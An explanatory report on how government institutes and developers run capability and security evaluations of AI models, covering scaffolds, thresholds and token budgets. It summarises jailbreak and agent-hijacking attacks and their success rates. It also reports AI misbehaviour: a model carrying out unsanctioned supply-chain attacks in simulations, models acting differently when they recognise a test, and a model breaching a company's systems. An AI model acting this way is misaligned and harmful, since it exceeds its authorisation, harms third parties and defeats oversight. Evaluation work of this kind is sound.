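# Combining capability and security evaluations of AI models: how it is done and what it can tell decision-makers

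## What capability and security evaluations measure

Governments and AI developers run capability and security evaluations on AI models, often in the weeks before a release. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers help it do its best, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. A security evaluation measures whether an attacker can hijack the model or get harmful help past its safeguards. Much of the published work comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials and companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, who may have access to it, whether to buy it and how to regulate it.

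### Models, agents and safeguards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A model cannot open a file or visit a website on its own. A scaffold, the software around the model, makes this possible by supplying tools, memory and repeated turns. A model that uses such tools to work through a task in many steps is called an agent.

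US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe a simple agent in their technical report on testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (US AISI, the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in 2025.) At each step, the scaffold sends the model a prompt containing the task, a description of the tools and a record of everything the agent has done. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The scaffold picks out the command, runs it inside a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the output to the record. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches its step limit. For hacking tasks, the tools included Ghidra, a program for taking compiled software apart.

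A score from such a test depends on both the model and the scaffold. When the same institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model a month later, the version they received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Even with these changes, a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

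There are two kinds of safeguards against misuse. Developers train model-level safeguards, such as refusals, into the model itself. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, for example filters that block requests before they reach the model or answers before they reach the user. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are system-level safeguards that detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI test several versions of the classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before deployment.

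Filters of this kind offer little protection for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can leave out the developer's filters and try to train away the model's refusals. One safeguard that does stay with the weights is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that the data filtering was effective and selective. Its effect would not necessarily last, however, if someone trained the model further to restore the ability.

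### Two tests of one model

The November 2024 tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a small example of each kind of evaluation. To measure capability, US AISI gave the model 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the model solved 13 of them (32.5%). The best comparison model solved 14 (35%), and a difference of one challenge is too small to rank the two.

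To test security, US AISI took requests about cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, drugs and other illegal activities from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. It sent them to the model first without a jailbreak and then with each of four jailbreaks, and had another language model rate the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the model's answers got the lowest score. With each of the four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5. None of the jailbreaks needed much work, because the testers took them from the internet or earlier projects and changed them little or not at all.

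UK AISI ran its own attacks and reported their success rates. In one test, it used a jailbreak that its staff had tuned on the previous version of Sonnet. The new version complied with 77.8% of HarmBench requests on a single try, and with 97.8% at least once in five tries. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or requests, and how many attempts the attacker had.

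In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Agent hijacking is another main family of attacks, in which the attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. The user is more often the victim of this kind of attack. A model may resist jailbreaks well and still be easy to hijack, so security evaluators have to state which attack they tried.

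### Three meanings of "security"

The hacking challenges above test capability, although many people would call them a security test. Published assessments use "security" in three ways. It can mean resistance to attack, which is what a security evaluation measures. It can mean skill at hacking, which is a capability. It can also mean protection of the model's weights from theft, which depends on the developer's servers, staff and locks and hardly at all on how the model answers prompts.

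Each calls for a different remedy. If a model is vulnerable to jailbreaks, its developer needs better safeguards. If it is very good at breaking into networks, the developer may want to limit who can use it, even if it reliably refuses harmful requests. If its weights are easy to steal, the developer needs to secure the computers that hold them, because a thief could run the model without the filters around it, much as anyone can with an open-weight model. Theft no longer matters once the developer has published the weights, but the model can still be hijacked.

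The phrase "national security" adds to the confusion between capability and security evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the purpose of CAISI's agreements with three AI companies as assessing the capabilities of the most advanced models as well as improving AI security. Much of what worries national security officials is models' capability to hack and to help with biological or chemical weapons. But when MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported the signing in May 2026, it called the deals "security testing agreements", which a reader could easily take to mean tests of how well models resist attack.

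### What a model does unasked

Neither kind of evaluation measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked for it. In a capability test the tester sets the goal, and in a security test an attacker does. A test of tendencies, or propensities, gives the model an ordinary task and watches for conduct that the task did not call for. In September 2026 UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software on which other people's systems depend.)

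A model cannot carry out an attack that is beyond its skill, so a low enough capability score limits the harm a bad tendency could cause. A high score does not show whether the model has that tendency, and a model that refuses every malicious user might still go beyond what it was authorised to do during legitimate work. Capability and security results cannot replace propensity tests, because propensity tests need their own methods and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

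### Why testers combine the two

A capability score measures what a model can do, but not who can get it to do so. CAISI wants to know what a model could do if it didn't refuse, and NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The resulting score is for a model that the public cannot use. How much of that capability the public can reach depends on how well the safeguards hold, which only a security evaluation tests.

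A robustness score, in turn, does not show how much harm an attacker could do after breaking a model's safeguards. The jailbreak results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet look less alarming alongside its capability results. The model failed two thirds of US AISI's hacking challenges. Without tools, it did significantly worse than human experts in all but one category of biology questions, though with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. An attacker who broke its safeguards in 2024 therefore got an assistant whose skills were uneven and mostly modest. The same break rate would be far more serious for a model that could take over a company's network by itself.

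Putting the two results side by side assumes that the ability survives the attack. It may not, since some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. UK AISI checked this by giving Sonnet a set of hard but harmless science questions, called GPQA, with and without its jailbreak. The model got 60.6% right without the attack and 60.1% with it. US AISI and UK AISI also report results on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools:

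| Measure on AgentHarm | No attack | With a simple template attack |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks on which the agent complied | 12.9% | 84.4% |
| Harm score, which also counts how well it did the task | 5.8% | 70.6% |

Among the runs in which the agent complied, the quality of its work was about the same with the attack as without, so the attack seems to have made the model's ability available without reducing it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agent complied so seldom without an attack that the baseline for quality rests on few runs, and because the simulated tools made the tasks easier than real ones. Harmless science questions are also only a proxy for dangerous ones. Still, a reader needs this check to combine a capability result with a security result.

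In 2026 UK AISI compared hacking skill across models and found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If open-weight models keep following this closely, even perfect safeguards on a closed model will keep an ability out of reach for only some months before anyone can download a model with similar ability.

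### How joint testing began

The UK government set up UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of advanced AI. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access, findings and staff. Its first technical results, in May 2024, covered both capabilities and safeguards. The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and the tests of Sonnet and o1 followed in November and December.

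People call both of those tests joint, which can mean either that two bodies test a model together or that one programme runs capability and security tests on the same model. The Sonnet exercise was joint in both senses. The o1 exercise was joint only in the first sense, because two institutes took part but they tested hacking, biology and software development, not safeguards. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek was joint only in the second sense, because one body ran both kinds of test. The assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 that CAISI and UK AISI published in July 2026 was joint only in the first sense, because the two bodies measured hacking skill and not security.

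Two bodies that test a model together do not necessarily run the same test. In 2024 the American and British institutes each used their own tasks, and o1 did better than the best comparison model on one set and worse on the other. It solved 45% of the 40 American challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British tasks at what UK AISI calls "cybersecurity apprentice" level, it solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. Someone who had seen only one of these results would have been too sure of how o1 compared with other models.

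In the British figures for November, no model in the comparison had scored above 36% at apprentice level. In December, one of those models scored 46% on a suite of the same size, with the same mix of public and private tasks. NIST's summary does not explain the jump. A change of scaffold between the two exercises would be enough to cause it, which is a good reason to check how testers got their scores before comparing them across reports.

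Both exercises were short, and the institutes warned against reading too much into them. Their report on Sonnet includes a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether the model is safe or appropriate to release.

In June 2025 the US Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned US AISI into CAISI and gave it a new mandate. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists capability and security work as separate tasks. CAISI is to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to compare American systems with those of adversaries. It is also to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems. The list mentions evaluations of security vulnerabilities only in connection with adversaries' systems and possible backdoors, meaning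 hidden behaviour that a secret signal can set off. In practice, CAISI also tests American safeguards, including Anthropic's classifiers.

The mandate relies on voluntary agreements. CAISI renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's public list of updates names only a handful, mostly of Chinese models, so outsiders can examine a small and probably unrepresentative share of the evaluations. Fortune (2026) reported that a presidential order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for the government to vet models for up to a month before release.

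The two countries cooperate with others through a network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers choosing benchmarks, bringing out a model's full ability and keeping results comparable. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) pairs the guidance with a paper by Singapore's institute on how to test a whole AI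 system rather than the model inside it. This distinction matters whenever some of the safeguards are outside the model.

CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to CAISSI. The change followed an order President Trump signed on 29 September, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's own documents (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). In industry "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that the order gives the term the existing legal definition of AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The older name remains more useful because nearly all of the centre's published evaluations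 carry it.

The centre's independence is a larger question. In November 2026 ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. After that report, on 24 November, the centre released a draft for public comment. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), gives guidance on measuring how much better people do a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. But a new assessment of an American model would be better evidence that the centre can still publish findings a developer or the White House might dislike.

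## Choosing the decision, the threat and the threshold before testing

Before evaluators pick any tests, they need to know which decision the results will inform. A software company, a regulator and a hospital may all ask whether the same model is "safe", but they have different choices to make, and a test that settles one can be useless for the others.

### Four decisions and the evidence they need

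A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm people could do with the version they would get. Estimating this requires both a capability result and a test of the deployed safeguards. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the model's capability without safeguards matters most, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.

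A developer can also limit who gets a model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first, at the US government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). For a limited release, evaluators have to find out which groups would gain most from the model and whether the developer can tell them apart. When the developer has vetted every user, resistance to jailbreaks matters less and the security of users' accounts matters more.

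A buyer mostly wants to know whether a product does the job. A hospital that wants an agent to sort its email should test the agent on similar email, with the permissions it will have in use, and try to hijack it through a message. The model's skill at hacking matters little for that purchase. CAISI wrote its draft guidance on automated benchmarks partly for procurement specialists, though NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* warns that such benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

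Officials who prepare defences need something closer to a forecast. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so they need to know what the model can do without safeguards, which systems are most exposed and how long they have to prepare. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a possibly temporary advantage. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published by OpenAI, urges governments to equip defenders before offensive abilities become widely available. OpenAI sells the kind of model it wants defenders to have, but its point about timing still holds.

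The same result can support opposite actions. If a model scores high on hacking tests and has weak safeguards, that is a reason not to release it to everyone, but also a reason to get it to the people who fix software as soon as possible.

### Building a threat model

Once the decision is settled, evaluators write a threat model. It describes the actor who might cause harm, the actor's resources, the target, the steps that lead to the harm and the step at which an AI model might help. Evaluators who skip this tend to measure whatever existing benchmarks cover.

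Suppose the actor has a biology degree, a small budget and a rented laboratory, and wants to cause an outbreak. This person has to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and spread it. All four steps have to succeed, so the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier steps worked. With invented chances of 90%, 50%, 10% and 50%, the plan succeeds 2.25% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this only to 2.5%. A model that raises the third step from 10% to 50% raises it to 11.25%, five times the original figure. A model could therefore score very well on a test of the first step while adding almost nothing to the risk.

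In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) builds its scenarios from the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. For biology, the lab tested models' knowledge of hazards separately from their ability to find errors in laboratory procedures. The second test is closer to the hard step in the example above. Including the environment is useful because a model with a command line and internet access can take steps that a chatbot can only describe.

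A model can help at the hardest step and still add no risk if the same person could manage just as well with a search engine, free software or an older model. Evaluators therefore need to compare what the actor could do with the model and with existing tools alone. C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks* lists newness among the five criteria a risk must meet for OpenAI to track it, along with plausibility, measurability and severity.

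Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose 2% of unskilled people succeed at some attack without AI, each of five successive models adds four percentage points, and the threshold for concern is an increase of five points. If evaluators compare each model with the one before it, none crosses the threshold, yet 22% succeed with the fifth. Comparing a new model with today's tools shows what its release would add, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release it. People planning defences should also compare it with a fixed starting point, because they have to deal with the total increase.

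### Why the threshold comes before the results

A threshold is the result at which the decision changes. Evaluators should fix the threshold and the set of benchmarks before they see any scores, because almost any result can look acceptable to someone who chooses the standard afterwards. If a model is exactly at the threshold, and each of five independent benchmarks has an even chance of placing it below, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1/2)⁵, or about 97%. A developer who could choose the benchmark afterwards would nearly always find a reassuring one, and a critic could find an alarming one just as easily. NIST's draft guidance also places the choice of objectives and benchmarks before running the tests and then analysing the results.

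Committing to tests in advance has a drawback, because tests go out of date and some turn out to be badly made. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had replaced placeholder tasks in its autonomy test with ones it considered stronger, and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Keeping the original tests would have given worse evidence. Evaluators can make such changes without undermining the commitment if they record each change and the reason for it before they see the new score.

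They should also decide in advance what to do if the test results are inconclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested had reached its warning level for biological and chemical risks. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. A rule that covers only results above or below the threshold would not have fit any of these cases.

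### Thresholds in force

The main American threshold is secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the text appears as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess the hacking ability of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The procedure runs as follows:

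1. A developer may ask the government whether a model, including one still in development, meets the threshold.
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials, among them the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
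4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, with the aim of strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore count back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Crossing the threshold leads to a review, but the order sets no pass mark for it and rules out using this procedure to create a mandatory licence. The order also covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous biological skills but modest hacking skills would not qualify.

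The government has also restricted models by other means. On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that this turned the voluntary programme into a licensing system in practice. The export controls and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 both came before the White House completed the framework in August, so neither shows how the secret threshold works.

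The EU's approach leaves more to developers. Independent experts drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code define their own risk tiers instead of using a common capability threshold. They define the tiers in measurable terms, based at least partly on capabilities, and state which level of risk they would accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the "systemic" risks of the EU act and the "catastrophic" risks of California's frontier AI law in a single process. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models it uses only internally.

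Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before deployment, and a model at the Critical level must also have them during development. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, for its hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

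The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a fairly simple rule. The company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required stronger safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, kept capability thresholds but added risk reports, which are meant to quantify the combined risk from all the company's deployed models. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May and revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat model.

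Shanghai AI Lab uses a red line to mark an outcome it considers unacceptable and a yellow line to mark a concrete scenario that could contribute to such an outcome. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone, where routine deployment with monitoring is acceptable. Between the lines, developers should strengthen protections and control deployment, and past the red line they should suspend development or deployment. In July 2025 the lab found that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed a red line, or the yellow line for hacking. Those models are now old, so the result does not apply to current ones. The yellow line is still a good idea because it gives developers time to build safeguards before they need them.

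### Vague, secret and movable

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for hacking vague and objects to its focus on automation, since a model might greatly help human hackers well before it automates their work. The commentary also finds it unclear how much assurance the safeguards would have to provide. But it considers the stakes fairly low for a model that people can reach only through the developer's servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the developer could then withdraw the model. This reasoning applies poorly to open-weight models, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

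Better wording can remove some of the vagueness. Anthropic's threshold for AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance, or only doubling the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity could fall far short of doubling the rate of advance, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. Version 3.1 specified that the threshold refers to the rate at which capabilities advance.

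Secrecy causes a different problem. *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says that developers have to engage with the government to learn whether the American threshold covers their model. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have moved it, and some object that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the wider framework was still unpublished in mid-October. When reporters asked about this in August, a White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests themselves, because published test questions can end up in training data. But the government could keep the questions secret and still describe the threshold in words, as OpenAI did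 for Astra.

Even a clear public threshold would not help if developers did not participate. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three possible gaps in the American scheme: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The complaint that companies move their thresholds has the most evidence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.1 of the policy states that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it, which is a much weaker assurance. Anthropic defends the rewrite as a response to more than two years of experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings.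 It also publishes every version and a log of the changes, so outsiders can see what moved. OpenAI announced its own rewrite when a model seemed to be reaching the top level, which is the worst moment for public trust. It still placed Astra at that level two weeks later, so the threshold had some effect.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer asks whether a model could let one unskilled person break into a small company's network. That question is too vague to test. The numbers below are illustrative.

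The evaluators begin with the threat model. The actor is an adult with ordinary computer skills, no security training, $500 and two weeks. The target is a company of 30 people with common office software and no security staff. To succeed, the actor has to find a way in, gain wider access, reach the file server and open a marked file there. The AI model might help at every step, by giving advice or doing the work as an agent. The decision is whether to offer the model to the general public through the developer's servers.

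The evaluators plan three tests:

- **The agent alone.** With safeguards removed, the agent gets one plain instruction and five attempts on each of ten simulated company networks. If it opens the file in at least three networks, the evaluators treat the capability threshold as crossed, because an unskilled person could type the same instruction. If it does worse, they go on to the second test, since a person might supply what the agent lacks.
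- **People with and without the model.** Two hundred untrained volunteers attack a simulated network. Half use the model without safeguards. The other half use a search engine, free tools and the best open-weight model available on a fixed date. The threshold is an increase of ten percentage points in the share who succeed.
- **The safeguards.** Fifty other untrained volunteers try to get the same help from the version meant for the public, using any jailbreak they can find online. The safeguards hold if nobody succeeds.

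Suppose that nine of the 100 people with the model open the file, against four of the 100 without it. The increase is five points, below the threshold of ten, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the study has not ruled out an increase of ten. The evaluators count the threshold as "not crossed" only if the whole interval lies below ten points, and they treat an unclear result as a crossing. This rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but it gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger study.

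| Capability threshold | Safeguards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | Hold or fail | Release to the public |
| Crossed or unclear | Hold | Release with the safeguards, keep the weights private and retest every month |
| Crossed or unclear | Fail | Give access only to vetted defenders until the safeguards pass a new test |

Before the first run, the evaluators record the threat model, the date of the comparison tools, the thresholds and this table in a dated document, and give a copy to someone outside the company. An agency that helps small companies defend themselves could use the same study, but it would act on the first column alone. If the result crosses the threshold, those companies need help even when the safeguards hold, because open-weight models may soon match the tested model.

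## Measuring what a model can do at its best

The first test in that plan is an automated capability test. Evaluators give a model a set of tasks, let it work without human help and have software grade the results. This is a fairly cheap way to compare many models, but each score depends on the evaluators' choices as well as on the model.

### How an automated test runs

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a useful example because it lists most of its settings. Z.ai is a Beijing company, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. One of the tests, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. A test of this kind usually runs as follows:

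1. The evaluators put the original program in a sealed-off virtual computer.
2. The agent reads the program, writes a new version, runs it and corrects its errors.
3. The run ends when the agent submits its work or uses up its budget. Evaluators usually set the budget in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.
4. Software runs the new program on test cases that the model has not seen. The score is the share it passes.
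5. The evaluators repeat the run, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, and combine the results across tasks.

Evaluators who run a model several times on each task can report its average success rate, or they can count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k tries, a measure called pass@k. If a model had a 50% chance of success on every try at every task, three tries would solve 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, of them. Real success rates vary more from task to task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A few more attempts would probably not have raised the share solved much above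 two thirds. Pass@k suits a threat model in which the attacker can keep trying, while the average is more useful to a buyer who needs reliable work.

Grading is easy when the answer is a program that passes or fails a set of tests. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as the grader and give it a detailed marking scheme. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* guide advises evaluators to check a sample of the grading model's scores against human judgements. It also warns that automation can lead them to focus on abilities that are easy for a machine to score rather than the ones they care about.

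### Elicitation

Something as trivial as an unclear instruction can make a model fail a task it is able to do. Elicitation means finding and removing such obstacles.

The prompt is the simplest thing to change. For its mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. The prompt gives no mathematical help, yet scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on 58 problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, placing second among five models, but a loss of five points would have put it last. CAISI does not say whether the model reasoned worse without the prompt or the grader had more trouble finding its answers.

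Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before answering. More reasoning usually raises scores and costs more, especially in advanced mathematics. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings for GLM-5.2, with reasoning at the maximum.

Tools and scaffolds can make a larger difference. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outside developers raised average success on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, by almost 40% compared with the best model in a basic scaffold. The gap later shrank, perhaps partly because the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference.

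CAISI tested every model with the same simple scaffold, which comes with Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. This makes the comparison more even, but it may not show what any of the models can do at its best. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. The international network's guide recommends grading every model the same way but allowing different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do.

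Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they try fifty prompts on the test questions and report the best score, some of that score is luck. To avoid this, the international network's guide suggests dividing the tasks into three separate groups: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. But a suite of 40 hacking challenges, like the one US AISI used in 2024, would leave only 8 to 12 for the final score, so a single challenge would change the result by about 8 to 12 percentage points. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a small suite may need a different split.

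### Switching off the safeguards

A model that refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) scores zero, just like a model that can't write one. To reduce this problem, CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of three American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with their system-level safeguards disabled.

CAISI tested all the models, including GLM-5.2, with their model-level safeguards in place. It did not test "abliterated" versions, whose weights have been altered to remove refusals, so refusals could have lowered some scores. They probably did not lower GLM-5.2's score for writing exploits, because the model never refused in a separate check on ten such tasks.

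This leaves a gap for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can make an abliterated version. If CAISI had aimed to find the most GLM-5.2 could do for a determined attacker, it should have tested that version too.

### Checking that the model runs properly

Evaluators often have to run open-weight models themselves, and can make mistakes when they do. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It chose a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users.

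Compression or a wrong setting can make a model worse without causing an obvious error. To detect this, CAISI repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, GPQA Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions) and AIME 2026 (a mathematics competition), and reproduced the results. This check is sensible, requires few resources and would catch most serious errors. But both tests consist of short questions, so the check might miss a fault that appears only when the model works as an agent for hundreds of steps.

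### Token budgets

An agent could keep working on a hard task almost indefinitely, so evaluators have to set a limit. A limit on tokens can be ambiguous, because the scaffold resends the model the whole record of its work at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final record contains 200,000 tokens, but the scaffold has sent the model about 10 million in total.

CAISI handles this with a weighted sum. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count at 23%, and total input tokens, including the repeats, count at 2%. The weights look like an approximation of cost, since providers usually charge most for output and least for input they have already processed. A long run might add up like this:

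| Kind of token | Number | Weight | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Unique input | 1,000,000 | 23% | 230,000 |
| Total input | 10,000,000 | 2% | 200,000 |
| Sum | | | 630,000 |

This run would fit within CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench, but not its budget of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. UK AISI states its budgets in total tokens, of which this run would use about 10.2 million. With this mix of tokens, a CAISI budget of 1 million is equivalent to a UK AISI budget of about 16 million. Comparing the two without converting them makes CAISI's limits look much tighter than they are.

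Larger token budgets help newer models more than they helped older ones, which tended to get stuck early. In March 2026 UK AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, published tests in which newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a doubling adds five points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 22 points, and adding another 22 would mean raising the budget to a billion tokens.

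Such runs are still cheap for an attacker. At the 50-million limit, UK AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. The intruder in the previous section's example had $500, enough for about 50 average runs. An evaluator pays far more in total because a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several attempts at each.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of three budgets, and every attempt uses its full budget. At $2 per attempt, one succeeds, so the cost per success is $20. At $10, eight succeed, at $12.50 per success. At $60, nine succeed, at about $67 per success. The $10 budget has the lowest cost per success, but an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability would still want to know that the model succeeds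 once more at $60.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. More tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and much less when it gets no feedback.

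The same research found that the number of tokens needed for a task grows with the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent that fails one of them may only have run out of tokens. Results varied a lot around this trend, and it may not hold outside the hacking and software tasks studied.

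### Two scores for one model

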